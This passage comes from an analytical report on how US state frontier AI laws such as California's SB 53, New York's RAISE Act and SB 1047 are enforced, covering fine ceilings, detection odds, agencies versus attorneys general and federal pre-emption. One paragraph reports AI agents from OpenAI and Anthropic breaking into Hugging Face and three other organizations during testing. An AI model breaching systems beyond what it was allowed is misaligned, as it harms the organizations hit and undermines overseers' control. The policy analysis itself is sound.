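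That calculation should not carry much weight, because it applies one New Jersey judge's decision to a different kind of law in another state. A judge has a reason to reduce the total when hundreds of small violations add up to $10 million, but not in a case about one skipped safety test. The dealer had also misjudged what the court would do. Despite its own past settlement, it had expected to pay less than $20,000, because courts in earlier cases had not gone above $75,000 even for hundreds of violations that harmed consumers.

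SB 53 is too new to have a record of awards, so its ceiling is the main figure company lawyers have for now. The first few judgments could reduce the law's deterrent effect without any change to its text.

Because awards differ from ceilings, the effect of the cuts also depends on how judges set fines. If judges treat the ceiling as the punishment for the worst imaginable case and scale down from there, cutting it by 90% cuts every fine by about 90%. If they first decide what seems fair and use the ceiling only as a limit, many fines would have been below $1 million anyway. The New Jersey court started with the first method but ended closer to the second, choosing a few hundred dollars per violation to reach a total the dealer could pay. Under the second method, the cuts matter most in serious cases against wealthy defendants, where a judge might have wanted to impose more than $1 million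 for a single violation and now can't.

### The reasons for the cuts

New York lowered its maximum fines mainly to match California. Morrison Foerster suggests that the amendments may make it easier for developers to comply in several states at once. That is a good reason to match the duties, since a company can then write one framework and one set of reports, but a poor reason to match the fines. A company that complies pays no fines in either state, and convenience for one that doesn't comply isn't worth protecting. New York also didn't fully match California, since it kept a higher maximum for repeat violations.

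Federal politics may have added pressure to lower the fines. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". A milder law could have seemed less likely to draw a challenge. Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine reprints, describes changes to frameworks, incident reports and oversight but does not mention the lower fines.

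A stronger argument for the cuts is that penalties should be proportionate to the duties they enforce. SB 1047 would have banned some releases, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report things, an approach the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "very light-touch". But fines depend on severity, so a $10 million ceiling would not have meant charging that much for every late document, which would be excessive. The same ceiling also covers a developer that releases a model without a biological weapons test it had publicly promised. Legislators worried about paperwork could have kept $10 million for broken safety promises and set a lower limit for missing documents. Newsom had asked for something tougher in his veto of SB 1047, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", according to the committee's July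 2025 analysis.

High ceilings have a drawback even if judges rarely use them. An attorney general with a weak case can threaten the maximum, and a company may settle rather than risk a judge imposing it. This matters most for developers just above the revenue threshold, for whom the original New York penalties were a real danger, and much less for a company that earns $10 million every few hours.

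Industry groups also feared that penalties would discourage useful work. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) links the limits on SB 1047's fines to the technology community's requests that the law not "quash innovation". ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reports that Wiener acknowledged many of the bill's amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry. The Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, later objected that SB 53's vague definitions could "unfairly penalize developers who are acting responsibly" and push AI development out of California.

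These objections were more about vague rules and heavy duties than the size of the fine, but the size matters when the rules are unclear, because a careful company can be fined by mistake. Suppose a developer estimates a 2% chance of a mistaken $10 million fine for each new model. Its expected loss is $200,000, compared with the $11.5 million it might earn by releasing the model three weeks sooner, so the fine would hardly be a reason to abandon the model. Moving out of California might not remove the risk, since Morrison Foerster points out that SB 53 isn't expressly limited to developers based there.

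A better argument for modest fines in laws of this kind is that developers write the frameworks they can be fined for breaking, so a higher fine gives them a reason to promise less. With $10 million at stake for each breach, a company's lawyers would probably replace "outside experts will test every model" with "we may consult outside experts where appropriate". That would reduce the company's risk of a fine but leave the public with a weaker promise.

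The effect depends on who controls what the framework contains. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules that require developers to publish or report more, which could make vague promises harder to get away with. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power, so a return to $10 million fines would be more likely to lead to empty frameworks there than in New York.

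## The chance of being caught and sued when enforcement moves to an attorney general

An earlier version of California's SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state regulator concerned only with advanced AI models. Senator Wiener removed the division in August 2024, in the same amendments that limited fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. His office played down the loss because the attorney general would have brought the cases under either version.

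That was true, but the enforcement probability, p, depends on whether someone detects the violation and whether the case succeeds, as well as on the decision to sue. The Division's work mainly affected detection and the chance of success.

### What the Frontier Model Division would have done

Under the March 2024 version of the bill, the Division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, advised the attorney general on possible violations, issued safety standards and published anonymized incident reports, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). By June, the bill also required developers to send the Division their safety protocols, any changes within 10 business days, and a report of each safety incident within 72 hours, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). From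 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division. The Division could charge developers fees to cover its costs, so its budget would not have depended on available state funds.

In the earlier example, a developer released its model three weeks early without the outside check it had promised. Under the June version, the Division would have held the protocol containing the promise and the certification claiming the company had kept it. Staff whose job was to read such filings might well have asked for the outside experts' report. Under the final version, the attorney general would have received a redacted protocol and could have requested the full one, but a lawyer in an office that handles many kinds of cases would first have needed a reason to ask.

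*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, attributes the change to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The existing Government Operations Agency took over three of the Division's duties: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Those three do not include reviewing certifications or advising the attorney general.

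The amendments strengthened one part of detection by making the rules for auditors binding, where the Division could only have issued guidance. The attorney general could also seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important. If those audits had worked well, they might have replaced much of the reading the Division would have done. SB 53 later dropped audits as well, so the law California enacted has neither audits nor the Division.

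### Who reads the reports and who sues

California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles earthquakes, fires and floods. Even if the filings make a violation obvious, that information still has to get from the office to the attorney general before anyone can sue.

New York's arrangement is closer to the one California gave up, because its reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS) that deals only with AI. The attorney general still has to bring the main cases. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, points to DFS's record of aggressive cybersecurity enforcement and tells developers to expect detailed document requests and comprehensive reviews. He also lists assessment fees among developers' obligations, which would give the office funding outside the general budget.

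Loring's forecast may be too confident. DFS built its reputation on regulating banks and insurers, which need its licence to do business and rarely refuse it anything, but it does not license AI developers. Loring also made the forecast in January 2026, before lawmakers passed the amendments. The law takes effect only in January 2027, so the office has no enforcement record yet.

In the European Union, one institution both investigates AI companies and penalizes them. The AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission formally imposes the fines, but the Office is part of the Commission, so no separate prosecutor with other priorities has to take up the case.

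### The AI Office's first four months

The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and used them within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some requests covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

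The requests about training data show what a specialised body can add. To find companies that have failed to publish required information, someone has to keep a list of those covered and check whether each has published. An attorney general's office can do this too, but its staff usually have more urgent work.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said both companies had told the European Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's AI Office therefore did not have to detect them. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that in October the responsible commissioner,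 Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that both companies were being investigated.

By late November, the Commission was still asking for the number of incidents, the places in the EU they affected, and the changes the companies had made since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Four months of inquiry is not slow for a case of this kind, but the delay matters to a company that heavily discounts future fines.

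The Commission might also lose. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) and Punto Informatico both report that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and these were in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. A court may have to choose between those readings, and until it does, the third link is well short of certain even for the best-equipped enforcer in the field.

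A specialised body also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups note that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and urge the Commission to be willing to go as far as imposing fines. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as they did under earlier EU data and security laws.

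### What an attorney general does better

An attorney general can use many more laws than an agency can. The AI Office, for example, has to fit a case into the AI Act. If SB 53 does not cover what a developer did, California's attorney general can turn to consumer protection, privacy or civil rights law, so a company cannot be sure that the words "where practicable" in its framework will protect it.

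Moving enforcement to an attorney general changes investigative powers less than people often assume. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, state attorneys general can compel testimony and issue civil investigative demands, which are orders to hand over documents before any lawsuit. Several offices can also investigate together, pool what they find and reach one settlement, which helps when the defendant can outspend any one of them.

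Elections affect the middle link in both directions. The same article argues that voters' interest in AI pushes attorneys general to act early. It cites a criminal investigation in Florida into a chatbot's role in a violent incident, a Pennsylvania case about a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist, and a letter to AI companies from 44 attorneys general about children's safety. Voters can picture the victims in all three far more easily than they can picture who is harmed when a company fails to send a quarterly risk summary to the Office of Emergency Services. An elected official with limited staff will therefore probably do more than a specialised agency about spectacular failures and less about missing paperwork.

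California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach fits that pattern. It shows that the state will sue the largest developer after a notorious incident, but it is little evidence of whether the state would sue over violations that drew no public attention.

### The people available in California

Attorney General Rob Bonta has been trying to build technical capacity. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In an interview published by Reuters in early 2026 and carried by The Standard, he called the effort an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". He talked mostly about sexualized images and chatbots that harm young people.

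SB 69, a 2025 California bill, would have required the attorney general to set up a permanent AI programme. His department estimated that it would need 28 positions and $7 million a year, and told legislators that it could not start without new money, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill died, according to the California Air Resources Board's *2025*, a page on state legislation.

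The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed fewer staff. California Assembly Budget Committee's *Hearing Agenda* (2026) lists eight permanent positions for SB 53, at $2.2 million in the first year and slightly less afterwards. These staff would review whistleblower complaints, write an annual report and enforce the Act. The agenda also lists four positions for a law on labelling AI-generated content and two for warning labels on social media. Even if the legislature approved all fourteen, the department would have half the staff it had estimated for a full AI programme. At the April hearing, committee staff recommended leaving the requests open.

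Because only a handful of companies are large enough to fine, eight people are enough for one lawyer to follow each of the biggest developers closely, which no agency could do for the thousands of businesses covered by a privacy law. Technical help is scarcer. The department expected to spend $250,000 on outside consultants for SB 53. Elsewhere in the agenda it estimates that computer science experts cost $500 to $1,000 an hour, so the money would buy 250 to 500 hours a year. One serious dispute about whether a biological weapons test was adequate could use up all of those hours. The state's Department of Technology, which also has duties under SB 53, asked for one manager and $360,000 in temporary help, according to the California Assembly Budget Committee (2026).

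At the proposed ongoing budget of $2.1 million, each position costs about $267,000 a year, including consultants. A contested suit that occupied four people for two years would cost the state about $2.1 million, equal to the programme's entire annual budget, and a court could award at most $1 million for one violation. Attorneys general do not sue to make a profit, but a supervisor would have a hard time justifying that suit over a consumer fraud case with thousands of victims.

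The department has much other work. In the year before the hearing, it filed more than 50 lawsuits against the federal government. In the fiscal year to June 2025, it spent about $20.4 million on work arising from the current administration, more than nine times the proposed budget for SB 53.

### Two enforcement records

California's privacy law offers a rough test of whether a dedicated agency makes a difference. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people rights over the data companies hold about them. The attorney general began enforcing it in July 2020 and was the only public enforcer until July 2023. That month the California Privacy Protection Agency, a specialised body created by voters, gained enforcement powers, and the attorney general kept his.

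The table counts the settlements and fines under that Act that the two offices announced up to the end of 2025.

| Enforcer and period | Cases | Total penalties | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, July 2020 to June 2023 | 1 | $1.2 million | Sephora, $1.2 million |
| Attorney general, July 2023 to December 2025 | 5 | $4.36 million | Healthline, $1.55 million |
| Privacy agency, July 2023 to December 2025 | 3 | $2.33 million | Tractor Supply, $1.35 million |

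Public cases rose from one in three years to eight in two and a half, and the attorney general, rather than the agency, brought five of the eight. The agency took 20 months to announce its first fine under the Act, against Honda in March 2025. It also issued several smaller fines, mostly around $50,000, to data brokers that had not registered under a separate law. Those cases require little more than comparing a register with a list of companies, much like the AI Office's requests about training data.

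Until January 2023, the attorney general had to give a business 30 days to fix a violation before suing, and the end of that requirement could explain much of the later rise. The agency may also have pushed the attorney general to bring more cases, since neither office would want to look idle beside the other. Nine cases in total are too few to separate these explanations, but they do suggest that a second enforcer adds cases rather than just taking over the first one's.

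The average penalty was also similar, at about $870,000 in the attorney general's later cases and $780,000 in the agency's. At least in privacy, a specialised body has not meant much larger penalties.

New York City's regulation of hiring software is a cautionary example of enforcement by an agency. Under Local Law 144, employers that screen candidates with automated tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, with fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

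For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required postings. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The others may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software has enough influence over hiring to be covered, and those that decide it does not have nothing to post. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is violating the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

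The department itself did little better at finding violations. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's hotline, three quarters of the calls about such tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

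If all 17 possible violations were real, the agency caught about 6% of them, among companies it had already chosen to examine. Some may not have been real, so the rate could be higher. Still, a business that knew these numbers would have little reason to fear detection. The agency relied on complaints from job applicants, who usually don't know that software rejected them, and its staff lacked the technical knowledge to look for violations themselves.

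The public is even less able to notice violations of frontier AI laws than violations of Local Law 144, because a chatbot's users cannot tell whether its developer skipped a safety test. An agency that waits for complaints would therefore do little better than an attorney general who does the same. The frontier laws do avoid one weakness of Local Law 144. They determine who is covered mainly by computing power and, in California and New York, revenue, so a developer the size of OpenAI cannot quietly decide that the law does not apply to it.

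### Detection without an agency

Illinois has gone furthest in having someone other than a regulator monitor companies, through the yearly independent audits that SB 315 requires from 2028. If a company has promised outside testing, the auditor will ask to see the results, and a company that released its model before the experts had finished cannot produce results from before the release. At least one outsider then learns of the violation within about a year, even without a whistleblower.

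However, the developer chooses and pays the outside auditor, and an auditor who finds too much may not get the next contract. SB 1047 addressed this with binding rules for auditors and penalties for those who lied. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, would have set minimum standards for AI auditors and let qualified ones enroll with the Government Operations Agency. Such standards make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, but they do not improve detection in California as long as SB 53 does not require developers to hire one.

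Employees are the other substitute, since a single engineer who knows that managers overruled the testing team can give the attorney general more information than a year of quarterly summaries. SB 53 protects some employees who come forward, and the attorney general must accept their reports and describe them to the legislature each year. According to Loring, the New York act signed in December 2025 barred retaliation against employees who report serious risks to the attorney general. The March 2026 rewrite omits whistleblower protections like California's, according to Wiley's alert.

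The EU has tried to make reporting easier and safer. Help Net Security describes a tool that lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff write to the AI Office and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaints about the model's provider. The tool for the general public does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, but this matters less than it may seem because the public seldom knows whether providers have met those duties.

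An anonymous reporting channel raises the chance of detecting a violation more than the chance of proving it in court. A tip tells investigators where to look, but a court will want documents or a named witness. A company can also easily search a small technical team for the source of a leak.

### Rough values for p

With these records, we can make a reasoned guess at the probability of enforcement instead of simply assuming one. The table does this for two violations, each with a $1 million fine.

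| Violation and arrangement | Detected | Sued if detected | Won if sued | p | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterly summary, SB 53 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | $81,000 |
| Skipped outside check, SB 53 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.07 | $70,000 |
| Skipped check, with an agency that reads filings | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.17 | $168,000 |
| Skipped check, with a yearly audit and no agency | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 | $240,000 |

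The Office of Emergency Services should notice a missing summary, and the violation is easy to prove, but few attorneys general would sue over it alone. The skipped check makes a better case because it broke a safety promise, but the state probably needs an insider to learn of it, and the company can dispute what it promised. An agency slightly improves the chances that a violation is detected, pursued and proved. An audit makes detection much more likely and also produces evidence to prove the violation.

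Other people could reasonably halve or double any of these numbers. With most such changes, p for a skipped check under SB 53 stays well below the 0.2 used in earlier examples, and an audit still raises p more than an agency would. The audit's advantage depends on honest auditors, and it disappears if half of them deliberately overlook skipped checks, because detection then falls to about 0.3.

How much an enforcement agency adds to deterrence depends on the fine ceiling. In the table, adding an agency raises the expected sanction by about $100,000 under a $1 million ceiling. Under SB 53's earlier $10 million ceiling, the same agency would have raised it by almost $1 million, from $0.7 million to about $1.7 million. That would have been enough to deter a developer from dropping a $700,000 outside evaluation, whereas under the $1 million ceiling dropping it is profitable with or without the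 agency. Restoring the Frontier Model Division without raising the fine ceiling would therefore mainly deter violations that save a company less than about $170,000.

### Cure periods

A cure period such as Texas's 60 days brings the chance of being caught and sued (p) close to zero for a first violation that the company can undo, such as a missing report. This is true however much the state spends on detection.

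Cure periods get violations fixed. In July 2021, after a year of enforcing the privacy law, Bonta's office announced that 75% of the businesses it had notified had come into compliance within the 30 days then allowed. An office with few lawyers can get many violations fixed by sending letters. But those businesses complied only after they got a letter, and the ones the office never wrote to had no reason to change. A cure period also doesn't help when a company releases a model before testing it, because the company cannot go back and run the test before launch. Whether a later test would count as a cure depends on the wording of the statute.

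### Federal pre-emption

Under American law, a valid federal statute can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. For a state AI law, this adds a fourth link to p, because the law must still be in force when the case ends. If managers see a 30% chance that it won't be, a p of 0.07 falls to about 0.05.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The department set it up in January 2026, but other agencies' steps under the order had stalled by spring, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The administration wants Congress to adopt a broader March framework that would stop states from regulating AI development, while leaving them free to enforce general laws against fraud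 and to protect consumers and children, according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

That exception would preserve much of the attorney general's advantage over an agency, because he could still enforce the consumer statutes even though he could no longer enforce SB 53. New York's new office exists to administer one AI law, so it would have very little left to do.

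Lawsuits can weaken a state law even if the plaintiffs never win. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new version drops important testing requirements. No court has yet given California, New York or Illinois a comparable reason to weaken their laws, and Loring expects any litigation to take years, during which the laws remain enforceable.

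The main threat in Congress to state AI laws has weakened since the summer. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those three subjects cover most of SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, although "new" could be read to spare laws already in force. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would displace only weaker state laws and keep stricter ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte, a Republican, has not signed on to the changes, but that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and may not need him in the House.

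The debate over federal preemption continues. At a panel on December 1, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year bar on state rules, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The head of a technology trade group replied that companies need one national standard. President Trump could veto a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place.

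Whether pre-emption reduces deterrence depends on what replaces the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an earlier federal draft by the same two representatives, which would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years. The draft would also have required audits every six months by licensed auditors with full access to a company's records, put a Commerce Department agency with $300 million in charge of oversight, and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

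Under that draft, the developer that released its model 21 days early would have faced a maximum fine of $21 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court counts one violation. The early release was worth $11.5 million, so p, the probability of being fined, would have to reach about 0.55 to deter it. That requires roughly an 82% chance at each of the three links, which would be hard to achieve even with two audits a year.

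## What is lost without action before harm or criminal penalties

The estimates so far assume that the state can fine a company as soon as it breaks a rule. Under the final version of SB 1047, California usually could not have done that, because the August 2024 amendments limited fines on developers to violations that caused harm or imminently threatened to. The amendments also removed the threat of a perjury charge against executives. SB 53 restored fines before harm occurs, but not the perjury clause or SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases.

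### What the August 2024 amendments removed

Accounts conflict on whether the amended bill still allowed legal action before harm was imminent. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) calls the change the most significant amendment and reports that the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024) agrees that fines required harm or imminent risk, but adds that a court could still order an injunction earlier. Calvin, whose organization sponsored the bill, described the change to injunctions as a simplification. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* first says the harm condition limits civil actions in general, then notes that the attorney general could also seek an injunction.

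The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on June 5, allowed a court to grant an injunction "only in response to death or bodily harm", harm to property, theft, or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The clause on fines had no such condition.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as both houses passed it in August, has the condition in the opposite place. It allows a fine on a developer "for a violation that causes death or bodily harm", property damage or theft, or that poses an imminent threat. A separate item offers "injunctive or declaratory relief" without any condition. (Declaratory relief is a ruling on whether conduct is lawful.)

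The attorney general could have sued for a court order, but not a fine, before anyone was hurt. Brookings was wrong to rule out early suits, and it overstated the harm required for a fine. The clause on fines covers any bodily injury or property damage, not just the mass casualties and $500 million losses that the bill defined as critical harm. California could have fined a company whose poor security let someone steal its model, even if the thief never used it.

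LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists two more drafts between June 5 and August, so some of the rewording may be slightly older. But Calvin and MultiState both date the new limit on fines to mid-August. According to LexBlog, the last round of amendments appears to have changed only the membership of the Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved regulations under the bill.

Calvin's term "simplification" is fair in one respect, because the attorney general no longer had to meet a special condition in the bill. He stresses that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he calls "high but reachable". The bar may have been lower for the state. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a law specifically authorizes a government body to seek an injunction, and that body will probably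 win at trial, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption.

The amendments removed some explicit powers. The June draft listed two drastic remedies, deleting a model and shutting it down completely, and did not expressly apply the harm condition to shutdowns. The final text replaced both with "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A judge could still have ordered a shutdown under those words, but might have hesitated without clearer authority.

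The harm condition weakened fines more than a lower ceiling would have. Suppose the developer spent $1 billion on computing power to train the model it released three weeks early. Under the June draft, the maximum fine for skipping the promised outside check was $100 million. If courts imposed the maximum and the enforcement probability was 0.17, the earlier estimate for a system with a specialised agency, the expected sanction was $17 million, which would have deterred a release worth $11.5 million.

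Under the final text, the state could collect a penalty only if the release led to harm or posed an imminent threat. If the chance of harm was one in a thousand, a $100 million fine that was certain to follow any harm would have had an expected cost of only $100,000. The attorney general might have argued that releasing an untested model was itself an imminent threat to public safety. If that argument succeeded in a tenth of the cases the state would otherwise have won, it would have added about $1.7 million to the expected cost. The early release would still have been profitable, unless outside costs or an injunction changed the result.

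### Anthropic's argument for punishing outcomes

Brookings attributes the change to a request from Anthropic. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi also attributes many of the last amendments to the company, which had written to legislators in July 2024 offering to support the bill if they amended it.

Anthropic argued in its letter that enforcing particular safety practices makes sense in a mature industry, where people know what works, but that best practices in AI were still a subject of original research and the state could easily require the wrong ones. As evidence, it said that its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, yet applying the policy to a product launch for the first time exposed many ambiguities. It wanted developers to have wide latitude to experiment, and to face greater liability if a defect in their safety plans caused a catastrophe.

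The final bill adopted much of this design. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how good its safety protocol was, how closely the developer had followed it, and whether the protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. A developer with a poor protocol would have faced little penalty until something went wrong, when it might have faced a large one. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

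Anthropic had a good point about how little regulators knew. If a regulator had ordered every company in 2024 to run a fixed set of tests, researchers could have wasted time on tests that soon became useless. A company that knows it will pay for a disaster has a reason to look for better tests.

But that argument is much weaker when a company breaks a promise it wrote itself. To fine the developer that skipped its own outside check, officials need to know only that it promised the check and did not wait for it, not whether outside checks are the best way to prevent biological attacks. SB 53 largely follows this approach, so it answers part of Anthropic's objection while still allowing penalties before a disaster.

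When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action" (Gibson Dunn, *Regulating the Future*, 2024). The law he signed a year later lets the state act before one occurs, though its fines are small.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the standard economic analysis of whether to make companies pay for the harm they cause or to set safety rules in advance. It finds that the better option depends on four things.

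Liability works better when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, which is Anthropic's argument. It also tends to cost less to administer, since courts act only when harm occurs. Rules work better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it might escape a lawsuit. Shavell concludes that the best policy often combines liability and rules, because neither solves all four problems.

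A company's inability to pay matters for frontier AI because the laws are aimed at catastrophes. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If someone could use a model to cause a pandemic on that scale, and the outside check would reduce the chance by one in a million, the check would be worth $16 million to the public. Waiting three weeks for it would cost the company $11.5 million in lost profit, so society should wait if that is the only cost.

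If the company is worth $500 billion, it cannot lose more than that, however many victims sue. Reducing the chance of losing everything by one in a million is therefore worth $500,000 to its owners, or $250,000 if victims had only a 50% chance of proving that the model contributed. The company would therefore skip the check, even though waiting would be better for everyone else. The threat of liability alone would make it wait only if it were worth at least $11.5 trillion and certain to lose in court.

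Raising damages doesn't help because a company that has lost everything can't pay more. Insurance helps only partly. An insurer covering the whole loss would want proof of careful testing before agreeing on a price, but a company has little reason to buy cover for damage it would never have to pay for. A fine imposed before harm occurs avoids the problem because it can be far smaller than the cost of the disaster. In this example, a 0.2 probability of a $57.5 million fine would remove the profit, and a company worth $500 billion could easily pay it.

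Shavell's argument is weaker for smaller disasters. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion disaster, the company could compensate every victim. It would also release early, but not because it was unable to pay.

A company can also escape liability because victims do not sue or cannot win. Shavell points to harm spread thinly across many people, harm that appears years later, and harm that victims cannot trace to its cause. The last is especially likely with AI. A terrorist might use models from three developers as well as published research, and investigators might never recover the conversations with those models. SB 1047 would have made liability after a disaster more credible by requiring developers to take reasonable care to make harm traceable to their models, but SB 53 has no such requirement.

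Beyond paying damages, a company that causes a disaster might lose customers, and its managers might lose their careers, as supporters of liability can point out. But those losses also have a limit, and executives may have left before the harm appears. Relying only on punishment afterwards is therefore hardest to justify for the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

### How an injunction differs from a fine

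Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes a price, which is money paid to do something the law permits, such as a parking fee, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something the law forbids. A company facing a price weighs it against the benefit and decides how much of the activity to do. A sanction is meant to be severe enough that few people want to break the law, even if the benefit of doing so varies.

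By that test, a $1 million fine for an early release worth $11.5 million is called a sanction but works like a price, because the company can pay it and still profit. If a court instead issues an injunction ordering the company to withdraw the model until outside experts finish their work, the company cannot lawfully pay to keep selling it.

Cooter recommends prices when officials can measure harm accurately but don't know how people should behave, and sanctions when they know what behavior they want but can't measure the harm. Nobody can estimate well how much risk a company adds by skipping a test for biological weapons risks, so officials couldn't set an accurate price for skipping it. But once the company has promised the test, the required behavior is fairly clear. Cooter's reasoning therefore supports enforcing specific safety promises with sanctions, though it helps little when a company's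 framework is vague.

A court order to stop sales can cost a developer much more than any fine in the state laws. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue would lose about $110 million in one day without sales, 110 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. A court is unlikely to stop all of a company's sales over one late test. But under the earlier assumptions, an order covering only the new model would reduce profit by about $550,000 a day, so two days off the market would still cost more than that maximum fine.

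A narrow injunction can cost a company as much as it gained by releasing a model early, without anyone having to calculate the gain. Suppose the company never commissioned the check, and a court later takes the model off sale for the three weeks the experts need. The company loses about $11.5 million, the same amount it gained. If the model were ten times as profitable, the gain and the loss would both be ten times as large.

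If the state obtains an order to withdraw the model only one time in five, the expected loss is $2.3 million, and the violation is still profitable on average. Withdrawal would have to cost the company more than it gained, which could happen if business customers had built products on the model and moved permanently to a competitor when it was withdrawn.

A bigger weakness is that an injunction can come too late. In the original example, the experts finish their work three weeks after release. If an employee tells the attorney general about the missing check a month later, there is no unfinished test for a court to order. Injunctions work better against violations that continue, such as poor security or a safety check that never takes place. A court might also order a company with a history of broken promises to get an outside monitor's approval before future releases.

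An injunction can also stop a dangerous release when managers misjudged the law or were willing to pay any fine, a benefit that a calculation of deterrence leaves out. For a model that might contribute to mass casualties, stopping the release may matter more than punishing the company afterward.

The power to stop sales is also dangerous if officials are wrong. A mistaken $1 million fine barely affects a large developer, but a mistaken order to stop all sales for a month would cost it more than $3 billion in revenue and cut off its customers. Judges therefore have good reason to ask for strong evidence. The state's shortage of technical staff would hurt its case for such an order more than it would in a dispute over a missing document.

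### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow

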